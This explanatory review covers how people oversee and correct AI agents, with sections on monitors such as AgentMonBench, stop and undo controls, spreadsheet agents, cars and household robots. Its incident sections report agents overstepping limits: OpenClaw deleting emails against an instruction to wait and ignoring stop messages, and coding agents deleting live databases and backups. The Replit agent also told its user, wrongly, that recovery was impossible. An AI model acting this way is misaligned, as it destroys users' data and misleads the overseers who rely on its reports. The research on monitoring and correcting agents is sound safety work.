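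The studies also drew on a narrow group. All 28 participants, eight of whom took part twice, worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Someone with less experience might find the list even harder to learn, or trust the ticks more. Many participants in the third study used the browser to redo the task, which may have hidden a difference between the designs. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. People prepared the lists in these studies by hand, but a real product would have to generate them automatically, with the risk of errors already described for summaries of traces.

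### The shortcuts developers use

Software developers have an easier way to check an agent's work because they can run tests on its code. In the interviews described earlier, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers had trouble reviewing agents' code and settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

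The developers were experienced. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve used agents every day. However, twelve worked for the same large company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. The interviews show which shortcuts developers use, but not how many errors those shortcuts let through.

Relying on tests makes sense when they cover what the user cares about, since running them takes almost no effort. But developers who rely on them may skip checks that the tests can't replace. The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted, for example, all passed the supplied checks. A parent who only recalculates the aquarium saving is taking the same kind of shortcut, because correct arithmetic doesn't show that the agent used the right prices.

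### Can software point out what to check?

If people can't review everything, a second program, called a monitor, could read the record and pick out the decisions that deserve their attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a set of software-engineering problems for testing monitors. The monitor has to identify consequential choices that the user should confirm, and it has to cite the evidence for them. The benchmark has three parts, each with 100 examples.

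| Part | What the researchers did | What the monitor must find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted important requirements from a project's description | Behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | Changed five documented behaviours in each project without making its existing tests fail | What changed, and where |
| FeedbackTrace | Took real sessions with coding agents and cut them off just before the user objected | The decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm |

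SilentSwap shows that a project can still pass its tests after a change makes it behave incorrectly. The researchers made 500 such changes, five per project, and each project passed its tests with all five in place. In one illustration, a scoring program that should accept only exact matches also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The researchers deliberately looked for changes that tests would miss, so the number doesn't show how often agents make them by accident.

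FeedbackTrace comes closest to the situation of someone returning to finished work. In one illustration, an agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors. Given the raw record, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Long records were harder. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third.

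The researchers then organised the record before the monitor read it. Ordinary code, without a language model, divided the record into numbered pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result. It then grouped each user request with the actions and replies that followed from it. This raised the range to 37–61%, and the average for the longest sessions to 53%.

The test behind these scores was easier than real use in one way, because the models were told that every session contained a decision worth raising. But they ran with reasoning switched off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that didn't.

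| Model | Decisions flagged, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Decisions flagged, organised record | False alarms, organised record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so its high detection rate is of little use. GLM-5.3 with the organised record was more selective, but even its alarms could be tiresome if few sessions needed attention. If 100 out of 1,000 sessions contained a decision the user should confirm, a monitor with GLM-5.3's rates would flag 54 of them, miss 46 and raise 144 false alarms, so only about one alert in four would be worth the user's time.

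In five small trials, Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In one, Codex had to choose the best setting for a classifier without being told whether accuracy or recall (the share of genuine cases found) mattered more. Without the review, it chose the setting with higher accuracy without asking the user, although recall fell from 100% to 33%. With the review, it asked the user, who also chose accuracy, so the result was the same but the user had made the decision. Codex ran each task only once with the review and once without, so these trials illustrate the method more than they show how often it works.

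AgentMonBench measures what monitors find, but its tests involved no users. An alert with a link to the evidence could make checking much easier, for instance by showing the parent that the agent used non-resident prices and which box it left unticked. But people might also take the absence of an alert as a sign that the rest of the work is sound, much as the participants in the third Magentic-UI study may have trusted green ticks. That would be a serious mistake with a monitor that misses nearly half of the important decisions.

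## Letting users stop, correct and undo

If the parent discovers, from an alert or by chance, that the agent used non-resident prices, their options depend on the controls the designer has provided. People correct agents in five main ways, and each needs different support.

| Correction | Aquarium example | What the user must know | What the agent must support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Don't buy anything" | That the agent is still working, and how to halt it | A stop control that works even if the model ignores the user |
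| Undo | "Take the pass out of the cart" | What the agent changed, and which changes it can reverse | Saved states, and a way to reverse each action |
| Change this step | "Use $18 for the five-year-old" | Which step is wrong, and what depends on it | Editing one step and redoing the later steps that rely on it |
| Change the goal | "We'll only go twice" | What the agent has already done towards the old goal | Working out which finished work still applies |
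| Change future behaviour | "Always use resident prices for us" | How widely the new rule will apply | Stored rules that the user can read, edit and delete |

The same remark can be a request to stop, correct or undo an action. A parent who says "No, not that pass" may want the agent to stop, empty the cart, choose a different pass, or never suggest that pass again. Separate controls for these requests remove some of the ambiguity, and the agent can ask about the rest.

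### A stop control that works without the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer it was running on and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, which is based on Yue's posts and screenshots.

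Yue blamed the size of the inbox. A language model can take in only so much text at once. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails filled that space, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction to wait. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the single word "stop". If so, her longer messages may have reached the model as ordinary conversation, while "stop" alone might have halted it. Designers can't expect a panicking user to remember which wording works.

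A typed instruction to stop works only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and follows it. A stop button can bypass the model by making the software that carries out its requests block every further click, command or message from the agent. The button needs to be on every device from which the user can start or follow a task. If, for example, an agent were deleting five emails a second, a user who took a minute to reach a computer in another room would lose 300 more emails.

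The control should also cancel queued actions and halt any other agents working on the task. It then has to show what the agent had already done, because a payment request sent a moment earlier may still go through. For example, the parent would know to check after reading "Stopped. The aquarium may already have your order", but not after reading only "Stopped". A robot also needs a safe way to stop, since cutting the power could make it drop what it is holding.

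Users may hesitate to press a stop button if doing so would lose the work done so far. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes the standard way to intervene while a model is reasoning: abort the process, edit the context and start again. This loses useful partial work. Letting users pause and resume the process would make it easier for them to step in when they only suspect a problem.

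### What undo can restore

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier mistakes. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which sets out a theory of how agents can change course mid-task, distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Software can always roll back the agent's information, which is only data, to an earlier point, but whether it can reverse a change in the world depends on the action.

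| Type of action | What undoing it takes | Aquarium example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Nothing | Reading the ticket page |
| Reversible | A second action that restores the earlier state | Putting a pass in the cart |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Buying a pass with no right to a refund |

To put this formally, let W be the state of the world before action a. The action is reversible if there is a second action, a⁻¹, such that

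a⁻¹(a(W)) = W.

Removing the pass from the cart meets this test. A refund nearly does, but the parent may lose a booking fee and will still have the confirmation email. Labelling both actions "Undo" would suggest that a refund reverses everything, so the interface should state what the user will get back.

Restoring only the agent's information can cause new errors. If the software returns the agent to its state before it bought the pass, the agent has no record of the purchase and may buy another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent works found such repetition in systems that save and restore an agent's state. One remedy is to require the restored agent to consult a separate log of irreversible effects.

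*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its surroundings together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use on the next one. This requires surroundings that software can save and restore. A company can do that with a test computer, but not with the aquarium's ticket system. Planarian saves local files and, for each remote change, records a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. This works only if such an action exists and succeeds. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, all these methods still depend on how the outside service handles a change once the agent has sent it.

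*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and finds that reversing external effects such as payments is rarer still. It also points out that when an agent takes an action, it must record how to trace and reverse it. For a ticket order, the agent might save the order number, the cancellation link and the deadline, since it may be too late to start looking for them once the user complains.

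### When the agent is wrong about what it can restore

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when the agent deleted a live database during what was supposed to be a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

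The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin wrote in a post, quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, that the agent said it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. This part of the story comes from Lemkin's account. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's statements instead of relying on them.

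Wrongly telling a user that recovery is impossible can do more harm than giving no answer, because it discourages a quick attempt. Suppose trying to restore the data takes ten minutes and rebuilding it takes ten hours. Trying first is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10/600, or about 1.7%, provided that the attempt can't overwrite anything the user still needs. A user who believes the agent's claim would start rebuilding without trying.

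A language model can say that backups exist, or that they don't, without checking. The interface should therefore get the list of saved versions from the service that stores them, and show their dates beside a restore button. An agent could also wrongly assure users that a change is reversible, so the list would help them more if they saw it before approving the change.

In a case reported in November 2026, an agent gave a much more useful account of its mistake. William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to update page numbers in his lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the agent told him which files it had accidentally deleted, said it had not restored them, and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history.

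Baude's recovery depended on a service that kept old versions outside the agent. Saved states offer little protection if the agent has permission to delete them. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, says a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups in April 2026 with a single request to a cloud provider.

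After the Lemkin incident, Replit separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback systems and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases limits what a mistake can destroy, even when nobody notices it in time.

### Changing one step

Many errors can be corrected without undoing the whole task. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that lets users inspect and change its decisions one at a time. It pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula, the cells it reads and writes, and an explanation. They can then ask a question, edit the step or let the agent continue.

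The researchers first watched eight people use a simpler prototype to plan a warehouse's restocking. Everyone found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what would change later. The prototype also had no way to revert a step. In PISTA, an edit that affects later steps therefore creates a new branch. The agent redoes those steps from the edited point and keeps the original sequence, so the user can compare the two and go back.

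Sixteen people then did one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them afterwards. Each task had five scored parts.

| | PISTA | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
| Relevant points when explaining the agent's work | 4.4 | 2.9 |

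The paper reports only the last two of these differences as statistically significant. Participants also sent fewer prompts with PISTA than with the other version, which averaged 4.00, but the paper gives two different averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19. They felt more in control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Fifteen used the branches, which suggests that people will try a correction when they know they can go back.

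Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in an agent's decisions instead of reviewing its output later. They argue that a final review leaves all oversight to the end, when early errors are no longer visible in the result. Someone who follows the steps can compare each one with what they expected, whereas a later reviewer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning. In a spreadsheet, the formula matters too, because one wrong formula can fill 500 cells, and correcting it is much easier than inspecting them all.

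The results support this argument more strongly for understanding and control than for accuracy. About half of the work was still wrong or incomplete with PISTA, and the count of detected problems includes some that the tool itself pointed out. Participants nevertheless trusted PISTA more, and one said they felt less need to check thoroughly. The experiment also changed several things at once and had no version that showed the same formulas and explanations after the agent had finished, so it can't establish that taking part caused the improvement. In He and colleagues' earlier experiment on plans, supervising each action didn't significantly improve results overall either.

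The participants were mostly graduate students, and the rest worked in financial analytics. Someone who can't read a formula would get less from seeing it. An agent that waits at every important step also makes no progress while the parent is cooking dinner.

Even users who found the faulty step could have trouble putting the correction into words. PISTA therefore suggests possible edits. An agent booking aquarium tickets for a parent could offer "Use resident prices" beside the ticket price, so that the parent doesn't have to know what the option is called.

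### Changing the goal halfway through

Changing the goal affects more than one of the agent's steps. In the earlier example with invented prices, the $249 Family pass saved $111 over four visits. If the parent decides to go only twice, day tickets cost $180, so the pass costs $69 more. The ticket prices the agent found are still useful, but its recommendation is now wrong, and so is any pass it has already put in the cart.

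*When Users Change Their Mind* (April 2026) tested six language models on website tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a requirement partway through. The models often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to make the website's state match the new request. Further messages from the user generally helped, but not consistently. Newer models may do better.

A parent who has changed the goal therefore needs a more specific reply than "Got it". The agent could say, "I've kept the ticket prices, redone the comparison for two visits and removed the pass from your cart." The parent can check each part of that reply, and before showing it, the software can check that the pass is no longer in the cart.

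### Explanations that double as controls

Users may also want a correction to last. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents explanatory debugging, in which people make lasting corrections by editing the system's explanation. A 2022 overview, *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describes it as the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in this kind of interactive training.

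The EluciDebug prototype looked like an email program and sorted messages about hockey and baseball into folders. It showed the words it used to decide, with a bar for each word's importance to each topic. Users could add or remove words, drag the bars up or down, and undo as many changes as they liked.

The bars controlled the calculation directly. EluciDebug estimated how likely a word was to appear in a message about a topic as

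(p + F) / (Σp + ΣF),

where F is how often the word appeared in the example messages on that topic, and p is a number of extra, imaginary appearances, normally 1. The sums cover all the words that the system used. Suppose that "goalie" appeared three times in the hockey messages, and that the system's ten words appeared 90 times there in total. The estimate is (1 + 3) / (10 + 90) = 4%. If the user drags the bar until p is 5, it rises to 8/104, or 7.7%. As more examples arrived, EluciDebug raised p in proportion to F so that the user's correction wouldn't fade.

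The experiment involved 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that gave no explanations and let them correct it only by putting messages in the right folder. The system began with ten sorted messages, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible.

| | With editable explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sorted by hand | 47 | 182 |
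| Accuracy score (F1) with a short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy score (F1) with all words in the sorted messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The F1 score combines precision (P), the share of messages in a folder that belong there, with recall (R), the share of messages belonging there that the system found: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). When the system used the short word list, each correction from people who could edit explanations improved the score about twice as much as one from people who couldn't. But the second group sorted so many more messages that a system using every word learned more from their work. Editable explanations are therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as when an agent buys tickets for a parent who won't correct many purchases.

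People who used the explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the system worked. Part of that gain may come from the test itself, since only they received a list of important words to consult.

Agents built on language models have no short list of weighted words for users to edit, so designers have to find something else that users can edit. Sabouri and colleagues cite two examples. SQLucid lets people edit a plain-language explanation of a database query, which made non-experts more accurate. A data-analysis tool by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) shows editable assumptions and steps, which gave users a greater sense of control. PISTA itself applies the same idea to formulas.

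Letting users correct an agent by editing its stated reasons works when the text on the screen is tied to what the software runs. A language model's stated reason may have no such connection, so a parent who crosses out "$20 is typical for aquariums" could find that the agent still uses $20. Kulesza and colleagues cite a study of learning thermostats in which people stopped giving feedback when the system seemed to ignore it. An agent should therefore redo the affected work after an edit and show what changed, or say that nothing did.

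### Turning a spoken correction into an action or a rule

People often correct a household robot by speaking to it. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug of coffee across a desk and its owner says, "Keep away from the laptop." The software has to turn the speech into text, match "the laptop" to an object in the camera's view, and then convert "keep away" into a form the robot's controls can use.

One way is to change how the robot scores possible paths. For example, it might choose the path with the lowest value of

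length + w × closeness to the laptop,

where w is how much closeness matters. Say the direct path is 2 metres long with a closeness of 1, and a detour is 2.6 metres long with a closeness of 0.2. If w is 0.5, the direct path scores 2.5 and the detour 2.7, so the robot goes straight across. If the correction raises w to 1, the scores become 3.0 and 2.8, and the robot takes the detour.

The robot can return w to 0.5 when it puts the mug down, or save the new value as a lasting rule. To save it, the software has to decide when the rule applies, but the owner's correction fits many rules. The owner may have meant this trip, any trip with a drink, or every trip. A robot that over-generalises by picking the broadest reading may later refuse to dust the desk or fetch the laptop.

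Later events can help to tell them apart. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the robot starts with the estimates in the second column and then passes close to the laptop with an empty tray while the owner watches without objecting.

| What the owner meant | Initial estimate | Chance of no objection | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This trip only | 20% | 90% | 26% |
| Whenever the robot carries a drink | 50% | 90% | 65% |
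| Always | 30% | 20% | 9% |

To get each new estimate, the software multiplies the two figures before it and divides the result by the sum of these products for all three rows. This works only if the owner saw what happened. If they were in another room, their silence is equally likely under all three meanings, so the estimates should stay the same. A robot that counted this silence as approval would become most confident about what owners want when they were rarely there to object.

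Email corrections can also leave the user's reason unclear. Kulesza and colleagues describe someone who moves a colleague's message about hockey into a sports folder and has to hope that the system learns from the topic, not the sender. Editing the word list lets the user state the reason. A spoken instruction such as "Keep away from the laptop when you're carrying a drink" does too.

Language models can also write rules that are broader than the user's words. Yue's instruction concerned one inbox, but when she complained, OpenClaw saved a rule against unapproved bulk operations on email, messages, calendars or "anything external". The broader rule may be sensible after such an accident, but it could also produce approval prompts for harmless jobs. Tom's Hardware notes that the file holding the rule survives the compression that erased her original instruction. But the rule works only if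 the model follows it, so a rule about deleting things also belongs in the software that blocks actions.

Before saving a rule, an agent should show the user the rule's wording and let them choose its scope, such as "just this trip", "whenever I carry a drink" or "always". If the user doesn't choose, the safer default is usually broad for a prohibition and narrow for a permission, because an overly broad prohibition usually causes delay and annoyance, while an overly broad permission can lead to unwanted purchases or deletions. The agent should also mention a saved rule when it affects a result. A parent who once said "always use resident prices for us" may have forgotten it by the time relatives from Oregon join the trip.

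## Cars, household robots and health devices

In cars, homes and medical care, an agent's error can injure its user. A driver whose car brakes unexpectedly may have only a second to react, and someone who has injected too much insulin can't take it back, whereas a parent who finds the wrong ticket price can usually take a few minutes to correct it. The user can often see or feel part of what is happening, so an explanation may have less to cover, but following it takes attention they may need for something else.

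### Drivers who must act and passengers who can't

The messages people need from a car depend on how much of the driving it does. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. At level 3, the driver can stop watching until the car signals them to take over. A level 4 car does all the driving within certain areas or conditions, so the person inside can be a passenger.

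| Person | Task | Time available | Poor message | Better message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, level 2 | Watch the road and correct the car | Often a second or less | "Car is braking" | "Obstacle ahead" |
| Driver, level 3 | Take over when the car asks | Several seconds | "Automated driving is limited" | "Take over now. Lane closed ahead." |
| Passenger, level 4 | Follow what is happening, and change the destination, get out or call for help if necessary | Seconds to minutes | "Route updated" | "Your drop-off point is blocked. I'll stop around the corner." |

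The level 2 messages come from an experiment, and the others are invented. Passengers can't take the wheel, so asking them to judge a driving manoeuvre would only worry them. They need to know what the car will do and what they can still decide.

Level 2 automation is becoming common in new cars, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities.

### What to tell a driver when the car brakes

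*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages for a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Sixty-four university students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, and the car braked when debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, some drivers heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and the rest heard no message.

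Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, going over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who also heard the reason for braking did so 1.06 times, but they felt the most anxious, annoyed or frustrated. Among drivers who didn't hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference to how often they left the road. Drivers accepted the system more readily when its message included the reason.

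Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" implies that the car has everything under control, so drivers become passive even about steering, which is still their job. They think the combined message made people anxious because it gave them too much to process. Timing may also have contributed. At an ordinary speaking rate, "Obstacle ahead" takes about a second, so it is nearly over when the brakes come on. The combined message has seven words and takes two to three seconds, so most of it plays while the car is slowing down.

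The safety result is less certain than it looks. The researchers measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and speeding, and only road-edge excursions showed a significant effect. If the messages made no difference, six independent tests would have roughly a 6% chance of producing at least one result this strong. The drivers were also all under 30.

The car braked only for real hazards, so the experiment can't show which message helps a driver recognise a mistake. "Obstacle ahead" gives the driver something to check, while "Car is braking" is true whether or not there is a hazard. A driver who is told of an obstacle but sees an empty road has a reason to suspect the car, and may be able to accelerate before the car behind hits them.

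### Drivers look away more, but don't seem to work less

A message has to reach a driver who may not be looking at the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare level 2 driving with ordinary driving. The differences in this table are in standard deviations.

| Outcome with level 2 automation | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
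|---|---|---|
| Lower mental workload | 0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other things, in simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing other things, on real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Supervising the car therefore seems to take about as much mental effort as driving it, but people see less of the road when supervising. A driver who feels as busy as usual may not realise how much they have missed. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 58 metres during a two-second glance at a phone.

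The result for other activities is harder to interpret. The simulator figure comes from only three groups of participants, and people may text more readily when they can't really crash. Vasta and Biondi also note that an experimenter usually rode along in the real cars, which may have made drivers behave more carefully. They found signs of publication bias in the research on workload and on other activities, but not in that on where drivers look.

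Drivers also looked at the instrument panel more with automation on, by 0.66 standard deviations. They need some of those glances to check whether the system is still active. But the increase is a reason to be careful with screens that show everything the car detects. Like the separate displays in the nuclear plant experiment, a detailed panel could draw people's eyes away from what they are meant to supervise.

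### Asking a driver to take over

A takeover request has to bring back someone who has lost track of the traffic, perhaps completely. The time left for them to work out what is going on and act is

d / v − m,

where d is the distance to the hazard, v is the car's speed and m is how long they have to listen before they know what to do. As an invented example, suppose the car detects a closed lane 150 metres ahead at 65 miles per hour. The driver has 5.2 seconds in all. If the request begins with 2.6 seconds of explanation, half of that time is gone before they know that they have to drive.

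Putting the instruction first avoids most of this delay. "Take over now" lasts about a second, and the driver can look up and reach for the wheel while the car adds "lane closed ahead". The reason still matters because it lets the driver start checking the lane beside the closed one. The request should also include which controls the driver now has, since someone who thinks the car is still steering could drift out of the lane.

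A level 3 car can give drivers more time by requesting a takeover earlier. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car normally has to wait at least ten seconds after a takeover request before it starts bringing itself to a stop. That is long enough to grab the wheel but may not be long enough to understand a complicated junction. For planned events, such as leaving a motorway, the car can warn the driver minutes ahead and then give the short request at the handover.

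### When a driverless car should talk to its passenger

Passengers have no such deadline, so the car can delay a message or leave it out. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared two policies for when a driverless car should speak, using 41 people who rode through a virtual city in the passenger seat. Under one policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the other, it announced an event immediately, after 20 seconds or not at all, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the car didn't have to detect whether the passenger was busy.

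Participants rated each event from 1 to 7. The arrows in this table run from the policy that always spoke to the selective one.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective policy | Felt interrupted | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 |
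| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 |
| Blocked drop-off | Watching a video | Waited | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Waiting worked best, making messages less intrusive without a significant loss of usefulness, and participants rated it as more appropriate. Silence also reduced interruptions, but participants found it less useful in all three cases. Averaged over all the events, trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was nearly identical under both policies (4.95 and 4.96).

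Some participants liked the silence because they could already see the pedestrian. Others took it as a bad sign, and one said it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". This matters for oversight because a passenger who sees a pedestrian and hears nothing can't tell whether the car has detected the pedestrian. A brief acknowledgement, such as a soft tone or a pedestrian symbol, might confirm detection with less interruption than a sentence, although Hamid and colleagues did not test one.

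People who trusted automated vehicles before the experiment were much more likely to rate the selective policy as appropriate (correlation 0.79). An automated taxi could therefore give more commentary on a passenger's first ride and let them reduce it later.

One weakness of the comparison is that each combination of importance and activity used a single event, so the results may depend on that event. The emergency vehicle is a useful check because the car gave the same message at the same moment under both policies. People still found the message slightly more interrupting under the selective policy. All the participants were 30 or younger, and most had never been in an automated vehicle. The messages were recorded, so passengers could not ask questions about them, and the car made no mistakes.

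University of Michigan researchers found that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before acting, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results for delayed messages. The arrival time is still useful 20 seconds later, but by then a passenger may no longer care why the car changed lanes.

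### Answering "why did it stop?"

A passenger who has just been thrown against a seat belt may want to ask the car a question. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a way to derive the answer from records of how a car drives. The method divides driving into situations and counts how often the car takes each action in each one, and where that action leads. If the car is in situation s, the chance that it takes action a and ends up in situation s′ is

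P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a).

The researchers list goals that the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross. They define the car's "intention" to reach a goal as the total probability of all the paths from its present situation that reach that goal. The method can then be used to answer a question about an action by finding the goal the action served. It can also flag odd behaviour, such as ignoring stop signs.

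This number is hard to interpret because it mixes what the car tends to do with what is possible. In an invented one-step example, a car brakes for pedestrians 90% of the time on an icy road, where braking works half the time, so its intention is 45%. Another car brakes only 50% of the time on a dry road, where braking works 90% of the time, and its intention is also 45%. Montese proposes comparing each car's intention with the highest value it could reach by always choosing the best action. That maximum is 50% for the first car and 90% for the second, so the first car reaches nine-tenths of its maximum and the second reaches half.

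The sample answers would not help a passenger much. In one, the car stopped because it had "a high intention to avoid collisions", which is true of almost any emergency stop. "A car cut in from the left" would be shorter, and the passenger could check it by looking out of the window. The answers also describe patterns in the car's behaviour, so if the car had braked for a shadow that its software misclassified as a vehicle, avoiding a collision would still be a plausible reason, and the passenger would not learn of the error. The approach has not yet been tested with passengers.

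### When a household robot gets stuck

When a household robot stops in the middle of the kitchen, its owner usually has minutes to find out what went wrong and fix it, though a robot that is holding something hot or standing near a child may need help sooner. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what the robot should tell a person who doesn't know how it works.

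Participants watched a simulated robot try to carry objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, for instance because the object was hidden, was too far away or stood too close to other things. Participants had to identify the cause and a remedy. They judged six failures without help and then twelve more with one of these messages:

| Message | Content when an object is hidden |
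|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed step | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed step and cause | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
| Last completed step and failed step | The robot finished scanning, but could not find the object |
| Last completed step, failed step and cause | The robot finished scanning, but could not find the object because it is hidden from view |

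The analysis covered 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group. Messages that gave the cause helped people identify the fault significantly more than messages without it or no message. They also helped people choose a remedy, compared with no message. Mentioning the last completed step helped too, probably because it narrows down where the problem could be. For example, if the robot has finished scanning, the owner doesn't need to check whether it reached the table.

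The fullest message was especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people couldn't see in the pictures. It improved both diagnosis and choice of remedy compared with no message.

These results are stronger for diagnosis than for repair, partly because the message stated the cause, so anyone who read that the object was hidden could pick "hidden". Choosing a remedy is a better test of whether the explanation is useful, and on that test the overall differences between the five groups were not statistically significant. An earlier study, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), did find that people chose remedies better when they knew the cause than when they knew only which step had failed.

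Where possible, the robot should also say how to fix the problem. Das and colleagues cite work by Knepper and others in which robots' requests for help succeeded when they told people what to do and which object they meant. For example, "I can't see the milk because the cereal box is in front of it. Please move the box" is a better message than "Task failed". If the robot doesn't know the fix, stating the cause still helps the owner look for one.

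### When the robot's diagnosis is wrong

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network on kitchen scenes to write the fullest kind of message from the robot's data. Tested on an office it had not seen, the network produced exactly the right wording about 82% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. It had the most trouble distinguishing "too far away" from "too close to other objects". An owner wrongly told that an object was too far away might push it nearer instead of clearing space around it.

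In a second study with 41 people, those who read the generated messages did about as well as those who read messages written by hand, and identified faults better than those who read none. They also chose remedies better than those who read none, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers had picked the best of the ten versions using the same office scenes that participants later saw, so the network may do less well in a new home. They didn't report separately how people did when the message named the wrong cause.

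Papagni and Koeszegi (2022) argue in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots* that everyday explanations should aim to be plausible, because no explanation describes perfectly how a robot decides and people tend to look for a story that makes sense. In their view, the user and the robot settle on a plausible account together, over several turns if necessary.

This is a reasonable description of when a conversation can stop, but a poor standard for fixing a fault. "The object is too far away" may sound plausible to someone across the room, and both sides could accept it after a short conversation even if it is wrong. When it can, a robot should therefore suggest a way to check its diagnosis. If the owner moves the object closer and the robot still can't pick it up, the explanation was probably wrong, and the robot should offer the next most likely one instead of repeating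 itself.

The experiments also covered only failures that the robot could detect, so it had already stopped and made the problem obvious. A robot that put a dirty cup back in the cupboard without detecting the mistake would report success and give no explanation.

According to Das and colleagues, robots in use at the time normally gave no explanation. Many robot vacuum cleaners now announce a stuck brush or a full bin. These machines have few ways to fail, so a fixed list of messages can cover most failures. A robot that handles hundreds of different objects will need something closer to the generated messages, which sometimes contain errors.

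### Noticing that someone wants an explanation

If a robot hasn't stopped, it has to decide whether its behaviour needs explaining at all. Stange and Kopp (2023), in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation*, review several ways to find out:

- The robot can provide a button for asking why it did something. This is reliable, but the user has to press it.
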